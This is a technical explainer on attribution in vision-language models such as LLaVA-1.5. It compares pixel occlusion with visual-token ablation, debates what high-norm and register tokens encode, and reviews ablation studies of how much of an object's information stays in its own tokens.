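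For attribution, this experiment has two limits. It measures which words a visual position resembles, which may differ from what the model answers. It also scores only the part's own positions, so it shows that context flows into the tail's tokens but doesn't measure how much information about the tail reaches the sofa's tokens. The flow out of the tail matters more for comparing occlusion with ablation. The same attention step makes both flows possible, but they may differ in size.

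### The dispute over high-norm tokens

A few positions seem to lose most of their own patch's content. Darcet and colleagues found that about 2% of DINOv2's patch outputs had norms above 150, while most were below 100. These positions usually lay on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. A probe predicted grid position with 41.7% accuracy on ordinary patches but only 22.8% on these, even though the encoder adds position information to every vector at the start. Accuracy at identifying aircraft models, however, rose from 17.1% with ordinary outputs to 79.1% with the high-norm ones. They proposed that the encoder learns to recognise patches with little to add and reuses their positions to store and process information about the whole image. The name "register tokens" comes from this role, after the small stores inside a computer's processor.

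Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found much the same in CLIP in *To Sink or Not to Sink*. In LLaVA-1.5, most encoder outputs had norms below 60, but three to five per image exceeded 100. The researchers averaged these high-norm outputs for each image, did the same with five random ordinary outputs for comparison, and trained probes on both averages.

| Probe on CLIP outputs | Chance | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
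|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten objects | 0.100 | 0.512 | 0.865 |
| Which of four brightness levels | 0.250 | 0.361 | 0.653 |
| Which quarter of the image the object is in | 0.250 | 0.295 | 0.310 |
| How many objects, one to four | 0.250 | 0.447 | 0.555 |

High-norm tokens were much better than ordinary visual tokens for determining the object's identity and the lighting, but hardly better for determining the object's location. While the language model generated its answer, each high-norm token received about seven times as much attention as an ordinary one.

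Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model, that the high-norm tokens are redundant placeholders. They averaged each image's high-norm tokens and found that the averages from 1,000 random images had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that vectors point the same way. Deleting these tokens before they reached the language model changed the average score over a dozen benchmarks from 52.7 to 52.8. When the tokens were left in, the language model made little use of them.

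Some of the disagreement may come from choosing different tokens. Fan and colleagues selected outputs with norms above 75 in CLIP's last layer. Luo and colleagues used a threshold of 100, and they report that high-norm signals are weaker in the last layer than in the second-to-last, which LLaVA-1.5 uses. Other work selects tokens by attention, which can pick out different ones. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, show that some positions in one size of DINOv2 attract a lot of attention without having a high norm. Arif, Dip and colleagues (2025), in *PAINT*, apply the label "summary tokens" to the quarter of LLaVA-1.5's patches with the most class-token attention in the last layer, which is 144 positions, compared with the three to five that have high norms.

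But the two main findings can both be true of the same tokens. Suppose every high-norm token is a shared vector of length 100 plus an image-specific vector of length 10 at right angles to it, and the image-specific parts of two images are also at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between the two tokens is

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.990$$

These vectors look almost identical across images, yet a linear probe can subtract the part they share and classify the image from what remains. So nearly identical vectors can still carry image content. Their similarity does suggest that this content is a small part of each vector, and it may have little effect on the language model once the model's own normalisation has rescaled the whole vector.

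### Decodable information and used information

Luo and colleagues' probes show that image information can be decoded from high-norm tokens. Fan and colleagues' deletion test shows that the answers don't depend on those tokens when all the others are present. Papers on visual tokens often mistake a successful probe for proof that the model relies on the token, or a harmless deletion for proof that the token holds no image information.

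An intermediate possibility is that the language model can use a token when it has little else. Luo and colleagues tested this by giving the model only the high-norm tokens, or only the others. With only the high-norm tokens, the model did well on questions about the overall content of simple images, but removing those tokens helped on questions about local detail in crowded images. This suggests that the model can use the information in high-norm tokens, but that other tokens usually supply it too.

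Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Intermediate States*, found a similar gap for ordinary tokens. They gave LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, one visual token at a time and asked it to describe the image. Given only a token from a patch of carrots, the model assigned about 80% probability to "Carrot", although that token had received almost no attention from the text in the full image. Yet removing any single token from the full image changed the output so little that, instead of measuring this effect directly, they used a weighted sum of the token's effect within its 3 × 3 neighbourhood and the neighbourhood's effect within the image. As with hiding single patches, a map made by removing one token at a time would give the carrot token a score near zero.

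### Are trained registers the same thing?

Darcet and colleagues also eliminated the high-norm patches by adding a few learned vectors, called registers, to the encoder's input and retraining the encoder. They discarded the registers' outputs at the end. These trained registers don't correspond to any patch, and the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 doesn't have them, but findings about them are often cited as evidence about high-norm patches.

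Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, give good evidence that trained registers hold information about the whole scene. They trained a decoder to rebuild images from DINOv2's outputs. When they kept an image's patch vectors but replaced its registers with those from a recoloured copy, the rebuilt image's average colour moved about halfway towards the copy's. A decoder given only the four registers recovered some colour and texture but few objects. These results show that a trained decoder can extract such information from registers, but not that a vision-language model uses it or that CLIP's high-norm patches contain it.

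Adding trained registers removes high-norm patches, which suggests that they may do the same job. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces high-norm patches to a small set of neurons and moves their large activations to an extra, untrained token. Models altered this way perform about as well as those with trained registers.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, compare trained registers with high-norm patches and argue that they differ. They broke each kind of vector into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a few active features out of many. Zeroing the five most active features cut the similarity to the intact representation by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for high-norm patches. But zeroing the five least active register features cut it by 47.05%, so the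 damage seems to have little to do with what the features represent. They also used the small version of DINOv2, where Darcet and colleagues had found no high-norm outliers, so the patches they selected, the top 2.37% by norm, may just be ordinary tokens with larger norms.

Replacing vectors across images would be a better test of what either kind contributes. The possible accounts predict different results.

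| What the token contributes | Delete it | Replace it with its average over many images | Replace it with another image's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image content found nowhere else | worse | worse | worse, with errors that match the other image |
| A fixed vector that the network needs | worse | no change | no change |
| Image content that other tokens also hold | little change | little change | possible errors from the conflict |
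| Nothing | no change | no change | no change |

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) ran the averaging test on a masked autoencoder, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden patches. The model has one extra token that acts as a register. Fixing that token to its average over 10,000 images left accuracy unchanged at all three model sizes (86.7% in the largest), so the register's image-specific content didn't matter, at least in that encoder. For LLaVA-1.5's high-norm patches, Fan and colleagues' deletion result is evidence against the first two rows, at least at the language model's input and on average over their benchmarks. Luo and colleagues' results with high-norm tokens alone support the third row over the fourth. The second row could still be right inside the encoder, where Lu and colleagues found that masking CLIP's high-norm tokens makes other positions take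 on high norms instead.

### Sink, dead and alive tokens

High-norm tokens are only a small share of the visual tokens that seem to do little. Fan and colleagues clustered LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens and compared the clusters across images to sort the tokens into three groups. Sink tokens are nearly identical in every image. They include the high-norm tokens from CLIP and some others that become attention sinks inside the language model, meaning they receive a lot of attention whatever the input. Dead tokens are also nearly identical across images but receive little attention, and they make up about 30% of the total. Alive tokens, the remaining 60% or so, vary with the image and lie closer to the language model's word vectors.

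| Tokens removed from LLaVA-1.5 7B | Average score | Score for locating a described object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| All sink tokens | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| All dead tokens | 53.7 | 57.7 |
| As many alive tokens as there are dead ones | 50.1 | 48.5 |

Removing the dead tokens improves performance, and nearly all of the gain is in locating objects. Even among alive tokens, individual tokens seldom have an obvious meaning. Only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's bounding box have the object's name among their five nearest words when they enter the language model, rising to about 10% after its seventh layer. But a token can hold information about a dog without being near the word "dog".

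In a token map, about 230 of the 576 positions may therefore score near zero whatever the image shows there. If a dead token lies over the dog's ear, ablating it would make the ear look irrelevant. Hiding the ear's pixels could still change the answer, because dead tokens form late. Their norms stay low until about layer 21 of the encoder, so other positions have some 20 layers to copy the ear's content. When the pixels under a high-norm token are covered, Lu and colleagues' masking result suggests that another position may take over the token's role, so occlusion might never show what happens without it.

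Anyone drawing a token map for LLaVA-1.5 could first mark these positions by comparing each visual token with the dead and sink vectors from other images. Yang and colleagues use a similar comparison to prune tokens, with a stored set of redundant examples from training images. The map would then distinguish positions with no usable token from parts of the image that the answer doesn't depend on. The 40% figure may not apply to other encoders. Fan and colleagues found the same clusters in the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5, which has the same CLIP encoder, but none in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, whose visual tokens are more varied.

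## Why do the two procedures produce different maps?

Covering a patch removes its pixels' contribution to all the visual tokens, while ablating a token removes all the patches' contributions to that one token. The two differ once the encoder has moved information between positions, and a small linear model shows how they are related.

### The contribution matrix

Suppose each patch $i$ holds a single number $x_i$, the amount of evidence for the answer in its pixels. The encoder and projector mix these numbers into tokens $v_j$, and the language model adds up the tokens with weights $w_j$ to get the score:

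$$v_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\, x_i \qquad\qquad s = \sum_j w_j\, v_j$$

Here $A_{ji}$ is the fraction of patch $i$'s evidence that reaches token $j$, and $w_j$ is how strongly the answer depends on token $j$. Substituting the left equation into the right one splits the score into one term for each pair of a token and a patch:

$$s = \sum_j \sum_i C_{ji} \qquad \text{with} \qquad C_{ji} = w_j\, A_{ji}\, x_i$$

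These terms form the contribution matrix, which has a row for each token and a column for each patch. The entry $C_{ji}$ is what patch $i$ contributes to the answer through token $j$.

Let zero be the replacement value in both procedures. Occluding patch $i$ sets $x_i$ to zero, which empties column $i$. Ablating token $j$ sets $v_j$ to zero, which empties row $j$. The drops in the score are therefore

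$$\text{pixel map: } P_i = \sum_j C_{ji} \qquad\qquad \text{token map: } T_j = \sum_i C_{ji}$$

The pixel map lists the column totals of the matrix and the token map lists its row totals. Both maps add up to $s$, because each counts every entry once, but their values can be distributed quite differently. Similarly, if a table counts commuters by home and workplace, its row totals and column totals both add up to the number of commuters, but most commuters may live in the suburbs and most may work in the centre.

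Real patches and tokens are long vectors, so $A_{ji}$ would be a matrix and $w_j$ a vector, but each $C_{ji}$ would still be one number. The choice of zero matters more. If occlusion fills patch $i$ with $b_i$ and ablation fills token $j$ with $r_j$, the two totals are sure to match only when

$$r_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\, b_i$$

For the two maps to be comparable, the replacement tokens should be the ones that the encoder produces for a fully covered image. If the pixels are covered in black, for example, the replacements could be the encoder's tokens for an all-black image. If the replacement tokens don't correspond to the pixel fill, the maps can differ even when the encoder mixes no information between patches.

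### An example with three patches

Suppose an image has three patches, with a dog in patch 1 and plain sofa in patches 2 and 3, so $x = (1, 0, 0)$. The encoder spreads the evidence for the dog over the three tokens as $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The maps depend on which tokens the language model uses.

| Weights $w$ | Pixel map | Token map |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
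| (0, 0, 1) | (0.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.2) |

When the language model uses all three tokens equally, the pixel map assigns all the importance to the dog, while the token map assigns half of it to the sofa. When the model uses only token 3, the token map assigns all the importance to the background. Someone who laid that map over the photograph might conclude that the model had guessed "dog" from the sofa, although the sofa's pixels contribute nothing. Both maps are correct, because the pixel map shows which part of the image the evidence comes from and the token map shows which tokens the language model reads it from.

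In LLaVA-1.5, the vision encoder mixes information across image patches in the same way for every question about an image. Only the weight of each visual token in the answer changes with the question. The two maps could therefore agree for "Is there a dog?" and disagree for "What is on the left?"

Two maps that agree are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose two patches hold equal evidence and the encoder swaps it completely, so that

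$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both maps are then (1, 1), just as they would be with no mixing at all.

Negative entries can cause the opposite problem. If a patch adds 0.5 to the score through one token and subtracts 0.5 through another, its pixel score is zero, while the tokens score 0.5 and −0.5. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) discusses a well-known medical example of such cancellation. A birth-control pill may cause blood clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which encourage clots. A trial that measured only the overall effect could find almost no effect.

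### Adding a threshold

Now suppose the model answers "yes" if $s$ is at least 0.4, with $w = (1, 1, 1)$, and we record only whether the answer changes.

| What we remove | Score left | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | Yes |
| Patch 1 | 0 | No |
| Token 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Token 2 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Token 3 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 0.2 | No |
| Tokens 1 and 3 | 0.3 | No |
| Tokens 2 and 3 | 0.5 | Yes |

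The pixel map has one clear peak and the token map is blank, although the visual tokens hold all of the evidence. With the threshold raised to 0.6, removing token 1 flips the answer, but removing token 2 or 3 still doesn't. Token 1 then appears to be the only one that matters, although the other two together hold half of the evidence.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about both errors and prefer a continuous score such as the margin. Removing tokens in groups also helps, which is one reason Neo and colleagues widen an object's token set by one or two positions and Yang and colleagues replace whole 3 × 3 blocks.

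### Estimating the matrix in a real transformer

In a real encoder, $A$ varies with the image because the attention weights do, so covering the dog changes how the remaining patches mix. One can still estimate the mixing for a particular image, as researchers have done for text models.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, hold the attention weights at the values they take for the given input. The output of an attention block at position $i$ is then a sum of one transformed vector $T_i(x_j)$ per input position, plus a constant. They treat an input as important if its vector lies close to the whole output $y_i$:

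$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}$$

This gives a table for each layer whose rows each add up to 1. Multiplying the tables of successive layers traces the evidence from the input to the last layer. Attention rollout, an older method, does the same multiplication with raw attention weights and assumes that attention and the vector already at a position contribute equally.

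The result is an estimate of $A$ and lacks the weights $w$, so it doesn't show which tokens the answer depends on. It has no negative entries, so it can't represent a patch that counts against the answer. It also leaves out the MLP steps.

Estimates of how much positions mix vary widely. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used gradients to measure how much of each input token remained at its own position in a text model. The median was 30.6% after the first layer, which would already make the diagonal of $A$ less than a third of the total. However, Ferrando and colleagues cite other work on BERT, also a text model, in which the existing vector outweighs what attention adds, so positions mix less. The gradient study also found that one could often still identify the original token after heavy mixing, so a small share doesn't mean a position has lost its own content.

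One could measure the entries directly in a vision-language model by covering patch $i$, replacing only token $j$ with its counterpart from the covered image, and recording the drop in the score. If the score is linear in the tokens and mixing stays fixed, that drop is $C_{ji}$. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so a full matrix would take $576^2 = 331{,}776$ runs of the language model for a single question about a single image. In practice, one would have to group the positions.

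### Crossed runs

The most useful grouping separates the object's own positions from all others, to measure how much of an occlusion effect passes through each group.

1. Run the encoder on the intact image and keep its visual tokens.
2. Cover the object's pixels, run the encoder again, and keep those tokens too.
3. Build a mixed list with the covered image's tokens at the object's positions and the intact image's tokens elsewhere.
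4. Build the opposite list, with the intact image's tokens at the object's positions and the covered image's tokens elsewhere.
5. Run the language model on all four lists with the same question and answer.

Write $s_{ab}$ for the scores, where $a$ refers to the object's positions, $b$ to the rest, 1 means intact and 0 means covered. With $w = (1, 1, 1)$ the three-patch example gives

| | Elsewhere intact | Elsewhere covered |
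|---|---|---|
| **Object's positions intact** | $s_{11} = 1$ | $s_{10} = 0.5$ |
| **Object's positions covered** | $s_{01} = 0.5$ | $s_{00} = 0$ |

Each part accounts for 0.5 of the full drop of 1. With $w = (0, 0, 1)$, changing the object's own token has no effect, and changing the other tokens produces a drop of 0.2, which is the whole occlusion effect. The crossed runs split the dog's column of the matrix into the entry at the dog's own row and the entries at the other rows.

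Ablating token 1 also lowers the score by 0.5 in the first case, but only because the sofa patches hold no evidence. If token 1 contained evidence from a food bowl in patch 2, ablation would remove that too, while the crossed run would leave most of it in place. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using replacement activations from a second, slightly different input for this reason, and because these are closer than zeros to what the model normally processes. But the crossed runs still depend on the fill that covers the object, and a mixed list can be contradictory, because the tokens at the dog's positions come from an image without the dog while the surrounding tokens still contain traces of it.

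This scheme is derived from the linear model and has not become a standard test. The general idea comes from Pearl's paper, where he calls it a path-specific effect. A change acts along chosen paths, while the inputs to every other path keep the values they would have had without the change.

### Why the two parts may not add up

If the score is linear in the tokens, the crossed drops add up to the occlusion drop even when the encoder is highly nonlinear, because both sets of tokens come from real encoder runs. If they don't add up, the cause is how the language model combines the tokens or how one reads its output. The thresholds from earlier are enough to show this. Here 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no".

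| Rule for "yes" | $s_{11}$ | $s_{01}$ | $s_{10}$ | $s_{00}$ | Drop, object's positions | Drop, elsewhere | Drop, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score of at least 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tokens are the same in both rows. With the lower threshold, either half of the evidence is enough, so neither crossed run has any effect and the parts add up to 0. With the higher threshold, both halves are necessary, so each crossed run has the full effect and the parts add up to 2.

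Pearl's theorem gives the exact relation. In the notation here, it is

$$s_{11} - s_{00} = (s_{11} - s_{01}) + (s_{01} - s_{00})$$

The first bracket is the drop from changing the object's positions, and the second is the further drop from then changing the rest. A crossed run that changes only the rest measures $s_{11} - s_{10}$, which equals the second bracket only if changing the rest has the same effect with and without the object's own tokens. In a medical example from Pearl, a drug works only together with aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only because the drug causes headaches. Giving the drug while withholding aspirin does nothing, so the drug's direct effect is zero although the treatment as a whole works.

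It is therefore better to report all four scores than two percentages. The scores also show what each group can do by itself. For example, $s_{10} - s_{00}$ measures how much the object's intact tokens restore when everything else comes from the covered image. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish breaking a working run, which tests what is necessary for the answer, from repairing a broken run, which tests what is sufficient. When either of two parts is sufficient, only repairing reveals them separately, whereas only breaking does so when both are necessary.

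Schaumlöffel and colleagues use a repair test of this kind on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, with attention heads in place of positions. They take a head's activations from a run on the original image, insert them into a run on a copy from which inpainting has removed the object, and divide the improvement by the gap between the two runs. The same fraction for the object's positions would be

$$\frac{s_{10} - s_{00}}{s_{11} - s_{00}}$$

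It equals 0.5 in the linear example, 1 with the threshold at 0.4 and 0 with the threshold at 0.6.

### Two experiments that come close

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 to count the points in scatter plots, read off coordinates, or find distances, extremes and averages. They paired plots that differed only in their data points. At a chosen layer of the vision encoder, they replaced one plot's activations with the other's, either at the positions containing points or at all the remaining positions, and checked whether the answer changed to the other plot's answer.

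At the earliest layer, swapping the point positions changed the answer every time. This mostly confirms that the method works, since a swap before any attention step amounts to replacing the image. In deeper layers, swapping the point positions had less effect relative to swapping the whole layer, while swapping the other positions had about as much effect as before or more. The spread described by the matrix therefore appeared in three current encoder designs.

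Swapping the whole layer always succeeded more often than swapping either part, and Tartaglini and colleagues conclude from this that the tasks depend on an interaction between the parts. That doesn't quite follow, because changing everything in the linear example also has twice the effect of changing either half, even though the halves don't interact. Showing an interaction would require comparing the full effect with the sum of the two partial effects, preferably using a continuous score, since their success rate counts only complete changes of answer.

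In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) edited the projected visual tokens, where the crossed runs also act. Their simplest images show three coloured squares in a row, and the model must name the colour of the square to the left or right of another. They replaced the tokens of the left and right squares with tokens from a second image in which those two colours were swapped. Each position kept its original colour, but the encoder had computed its new tokens for the opposite side of the image.

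Replacing only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but also replacing those for the strips of background above and below the squares switched the answer to the colour on the other side. The other four models behaved similarly. So the answer depended on information about the squares' order that the encoder had put into blank background, much like the example with $w = (0, 0, 1)$. No run replaced only the background, so the comparison can't show whether replacing the strips alone would switch the answer.

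They then removed the encoder's information about order by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the one in three expected by chance, because the language model computed its own order in its middle layers. In this condition, swapping the squares' states in those layers did change the answer. Removing one source of evidence had brought another into use, which Heimersheim and Nanda call backup behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda report that such a backup can compensate for about 70% of the lost effect in text models, so an ablation score may understate what a token normally contributes.

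Text positions later in the model can also act as a backup route for visual information. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave a model an image of pure noise, but replaced the states at the text positions in every layer with those from a run on the real image. The model recovered the right answer from the text states alone. When the real visual tokens competed with them, however, the text states didn't override the image. Within the text, the words that name objects seem to hold most of the information about location. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), swapping the states at those words and their immediate neighbours changed the model's output far more than swapping the states at other words. This backup route matters mainly for interventions partway through the language model, because ablating a visual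 token at the input removes its evidence before any text position can copy it.

### Inserting one patch at a time

All the maps so far come from removing something from a complete image. The method in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (CAAP; Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a blank image and inserts one patch's activations. CAAP was developed for vision transformers that classify images.

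They first run the classifier on the photograph and on a blank image and store the activations from both runs. For each patch, they take the 3 × 3 block around it and insert the photograph's activations for that block into the blank run, from the first layer to layer 16 of 24. All other patches keep their blank activations. The class token attends to this mixture in every layer, and the final score for the photograph's class is the patch's attribution.

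In the linear model, putting token $j$ into an otherwise empty list gives a score of $w_j v_j$, the same row total that ablation gives. CAAP is therefore closer to a token map than to a pixel map, although it works inside the encoder. CAAP and ablation differ when evidence is redundant, as in the photograph with two dogs, because inserting either dog alone gives a high score. Inserting raw pixels would also handle redundant evidence, but a lone patch of fur on a blank image may be unrecognisable, whereas the inserted activations already include context from the rest of the dog.

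The stopping layer limits how much evidence each row collects from elsewhere. Izadi and colleagues found that attention between patches of the same object is strongest in the middle layers, after which attention to the background grows. CAAP scored best when patching stopped around those layers and worse when it continued into later ones. LLaVA-1.5 takes its features from layer 23 of 24, well past that point, so its visual tokens are probably less tied to their own patches than the activations CAAP uses.

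On a CLIP encoder of the same family as LLaVA-1.5's, CAAP had a deletion score of 34.4%, against 44.3% for the best of nine other methods. Its insertion score was only slightly better than the next best (75.9% against 75.2%). Its highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 74% of images, compared with 56% for the next best method, but with DINOv2 its figure was only 41%, lower than for two of the other methods. On the combined deletion and insertion measure, CAAP also scored better than inserting and deleting the same 3 × 3 blocks as pixels for all four large encoders tested. The colour of the blank image hardly affected these scores. Using a single patch instead of the block gave the worst results, which is another sign that evidence spreads to neighbouring positions.

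CAAP measures each block separately, so it can miss evidence that matters only in combination. Izadi and colleagues leave its use in multimodal models as an open question. LLaVA-1.5 has no single class score, and its language model takes input from the patch positions that CAAP would leave blank.

### Reading the two maps together

At any grid position, each map can be high or low, which gives four patterns. The two patterns in which the maps disagree often appear in the same image, one where the evidence starts and the other where the language model reads it. Redundancy and the choice of replacement can also produce any of the four patterns, so the last column lists a suggested further run for each.

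| Pixel map | Token map | Simplest explanation | Rival explanations | A run that helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The evidence is here, and the language model reads it here | The patch's evidence has moved away and the token holds evidence from other patches; both replacements disturb the model | Cover the patch but take only its own token from the covered image. A large drop means that its evidence stayed here |
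| High | Low | The evidence starts here, and the language model reads it from other tokens | Several tokens hold copies, so removing one changes little; the score counts only flips; the fill adds a misleading shape | Make both crossed runs, and ablate a group of tokens. If neither crossed run lowers the score but full occlusion does, suspect copies |
| Low | High | The token has collected evidence from other patches | The patch's effects through different tokens cancel out; its neighbours show the same thing; the replacement vector disturbs the language model | Cover the suspected source and take only this token from the covered image. Repeat the ablation with an average token |
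| Low | Low | The answer doesn't depend on this place | Another place holds the same evidence, as with two dogs; the fill resembles what it covers; a backup takes over | Remove several places together, and change the fill |

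## How much of an object's information stays in its own visual tokens?

If the encoder left all the evidence for an object at the object's own grid positions, replacing those visual tokens would impair the model about as much as covering the object's pixels. Neo and colleagues ran the best-known test of this on LLaVA-1.5. They used pixel-space occlusion to choose the images and token-space ablation to get the results, so their study incidentally compares the two methods.

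### Small objects in simple photographs

Neo and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects. They picked photographs with fewer than four outlined objects and a small target (about 2–4% of the image) that was the only one of its kind. They then covered the target with noise and kept a photograph only if the model identified the target in the original but not in the noisy copy, which left 4,318 images. This filter is meant to remove images in which the model can guess the target from its surroundings, such as a computer mouse beside a keyboard.

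For the ablation, they replaced some visual tokens with an average token, computed from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They tested the effect in three ways:

- They asked for a description and checked whether it contained the object's name.
- They asked whether the object was in the image and counted flips from "Yes" to "No".
- For 100 hand-picked images, they asked an open question such as "What is on the bed?", started the reply with "It is a", and compared the next token.

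The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced in LLaVA-1.5 | Average number | Descriptions | Yes/no answers | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Random tokens | 100 | 7% | 0% | 4% |
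| Random tokens | 250 | 24% | 0% | 17% |

Neo and colleagues head these columns "Decrease", but they write in the caption that a lower percentage means a greater impact. The headings must be right, because if the caption were right, replacing 250 random tokens would do less harm than replacing 100.

They also chose tokens by importance using Integrated Gradients, an attribution method. It ranks tokens by how strongly the score for "Yes" responds to each one, adding up gradients over 50 steps between a baseline input and the real one. On all three tests, replacing the top-ranked tokens did less damage than replacing a similar number of object tokens.

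The evidence is concentrated in one area, but that area is larger than the object. Replacing about 13 object tokens makes more answers wrong than replacing 250 random ones, which is 43% of the image. In their abstract, Neo and colleagues report a drop of over 70% from removing "object-specific tokens". For LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, a drop that large requires removing the set of 33 tokens, about 21 of which lie next to the object. Removing only the object's own tokens causes a 33% drop.

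The sample also looks much smaller than 4,318. The description and yes/no figures for the object tokens, with or without neighbours, are all multiples of 1/39 (33.33% is 13/39, 15.38% is 6/39 and 71.79% is 28/39), and the figures for random tokens fit 41 images. Neo and colleagues don't explain this. If there were only 39 images, the true rate behind the 15% for yes/no questions could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 30%. The effect of adding the adjacent tokens is better supported, since failures rose from 13 to 28 out of 39. It also appears in LLaVA-Phi, a related model whose yes/no figures fit 488 images, where adding the adjacent tokens raised the share of broken yes/no answers from 28% to 86%.

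### Why the answers survive

Noise over the object's pixels makes the model fail on every image in the set, while ablating the object's own tokens usually doesn't. The set includes only images on which occlusion works, which guarantees the 100%. The gap is therefore not strong evidence that occlusion removes more information, since this filter would produce a gap even between two equally strong methods. Suppose each method breaks 60 answers out of 100, and both break 40 of the same ones. Among the 60 images on which occlusion works, occlusion scores 100% and ablation 67%. If we filter by ablation instead, the scores swap.

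The filter establishes only that, on these images, the model can't identify the object from the surrounding pixels plus a patch of noise. The model can often still identify it from the surrounding tokens plus a block of average tokens. There are several possible reasons for this difference.

The encoder mixes information between tokens, and the large effect of ablating adjacent tokens suggests that much of the object's content ends up in the neighbouring tokens.

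But those neighbours may contain bits of the object. An object's outline seldom follows the patch grid, so a mask that excludes partly covered patches would leave, say, the tip of a dog's ear in the input. Neo and colleagues select the patches that contained the object but don't say how much of a patch the object must cover. In an object of only 12.6 tokens, most tokens lie on the edge, so the threshold could matter a lot.

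The two methods also differ in what replaces the object, which is noise in pixel space and an average token in token space. Pixel noise changes the surrounding tokens too, so it might prevent a guess that the model could still make if those tokens were clean. A crossed run could test this by taking only the object's own tokens from the noisy copy and keeping the rest clean. If the model still gives the same answer, the average token isn't the reason the answer stays the same under token ablation.

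Finally, it isn't clear that all three tests used the same filter. Neo and colleagues don't specify which question they asked about the noisy copies. This matters most for yes/no questions, because models tend to answer "yes". When Schaumlöffel and colleagues erased objects from photographs, the two LLaVA-1.5 models and InternVL-3.5 still answered "yes" in 56–70% of cases, but named the erased object in only 27–45% when asked to list the objects. A photograph could therefore pass a filter based on descriptions and still get a "yes" with the object hidden. In that case, we could infer little about information in other tokens from the 85% of yes/no answers that survived ablation. The hand-picked open questions may not have gone through the noise filter at all.

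### A wider mask and a different filter

Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the ablations with a wider range of object sizes, from 0.4% to 60% of the image. They started with 6,403 outlined objects from COCO's validation images, after correcting errors in the outlines. They inpainted the background over each object instead of adding noise. They kept the 2,248 objects that all three models identified in the original image and missed in the inpainted copy.

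Their mask includes every token whose patch overlaps the object by at least one pixel. They also shrank and widened this mask by one or two tokens. For classification, the model had to list the objects in the image, choosing from COCO's categories, and an answer was correct if it included the target. For localization, it had to give the coordinates of the target's bounding box. They measured the intersection over union of the predicted and true boxes and averaged the success rates at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

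| Tokens replaced | Share of image tokens | Classification, 7B | Localization, 7B | Classification, 13B | Localization, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.1% | 35.3% | 65.3% | 47.0% |
| Object without its outer ring | 3% | 55.3% | 31.7% | 65.5% | 43.7% |
| Object | 8% | 19.4% | 5.9% | 31.4% | 7.4% |
| Object and one ring more | 14% | 11.3% | 0.7% | 15.1% | 0.6% |
| Object and two rings more | 21% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 12.5% | 0.3% |
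| Highest gradients | 8% | 44.0% | 15.8% | 49.2% | 13.1% |
| Random | 8% | 56.6% | 35.1% | 63.9% | 45.3% |
| Register tokens | 1% | 59.5% | 35.1% | 65.0% | 46.5% |

The object's own tokens matter more here than in Neo and colleagues' results. Replacing them eliminates two-thirds of the 7B model's correct classifications and over 80% of its correct boxes. The wider mask, larger objects and different question may partly explain the difference.

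The extra ring is more informative than before, because it shouldn't contain any of the object's pixels. Adding it to the ablation nearly halves the remaining classifications in the 7B model and more than halves them in the 13B model, which coarse masks can't easily explain. But this also removes the object's surroundings, such as the hand holding a cup, so it still doesn't separate information that the encoder copied outwards from ordinary context. Covering the pixels under the ring while leaving the object visible would show how much that context contributes.

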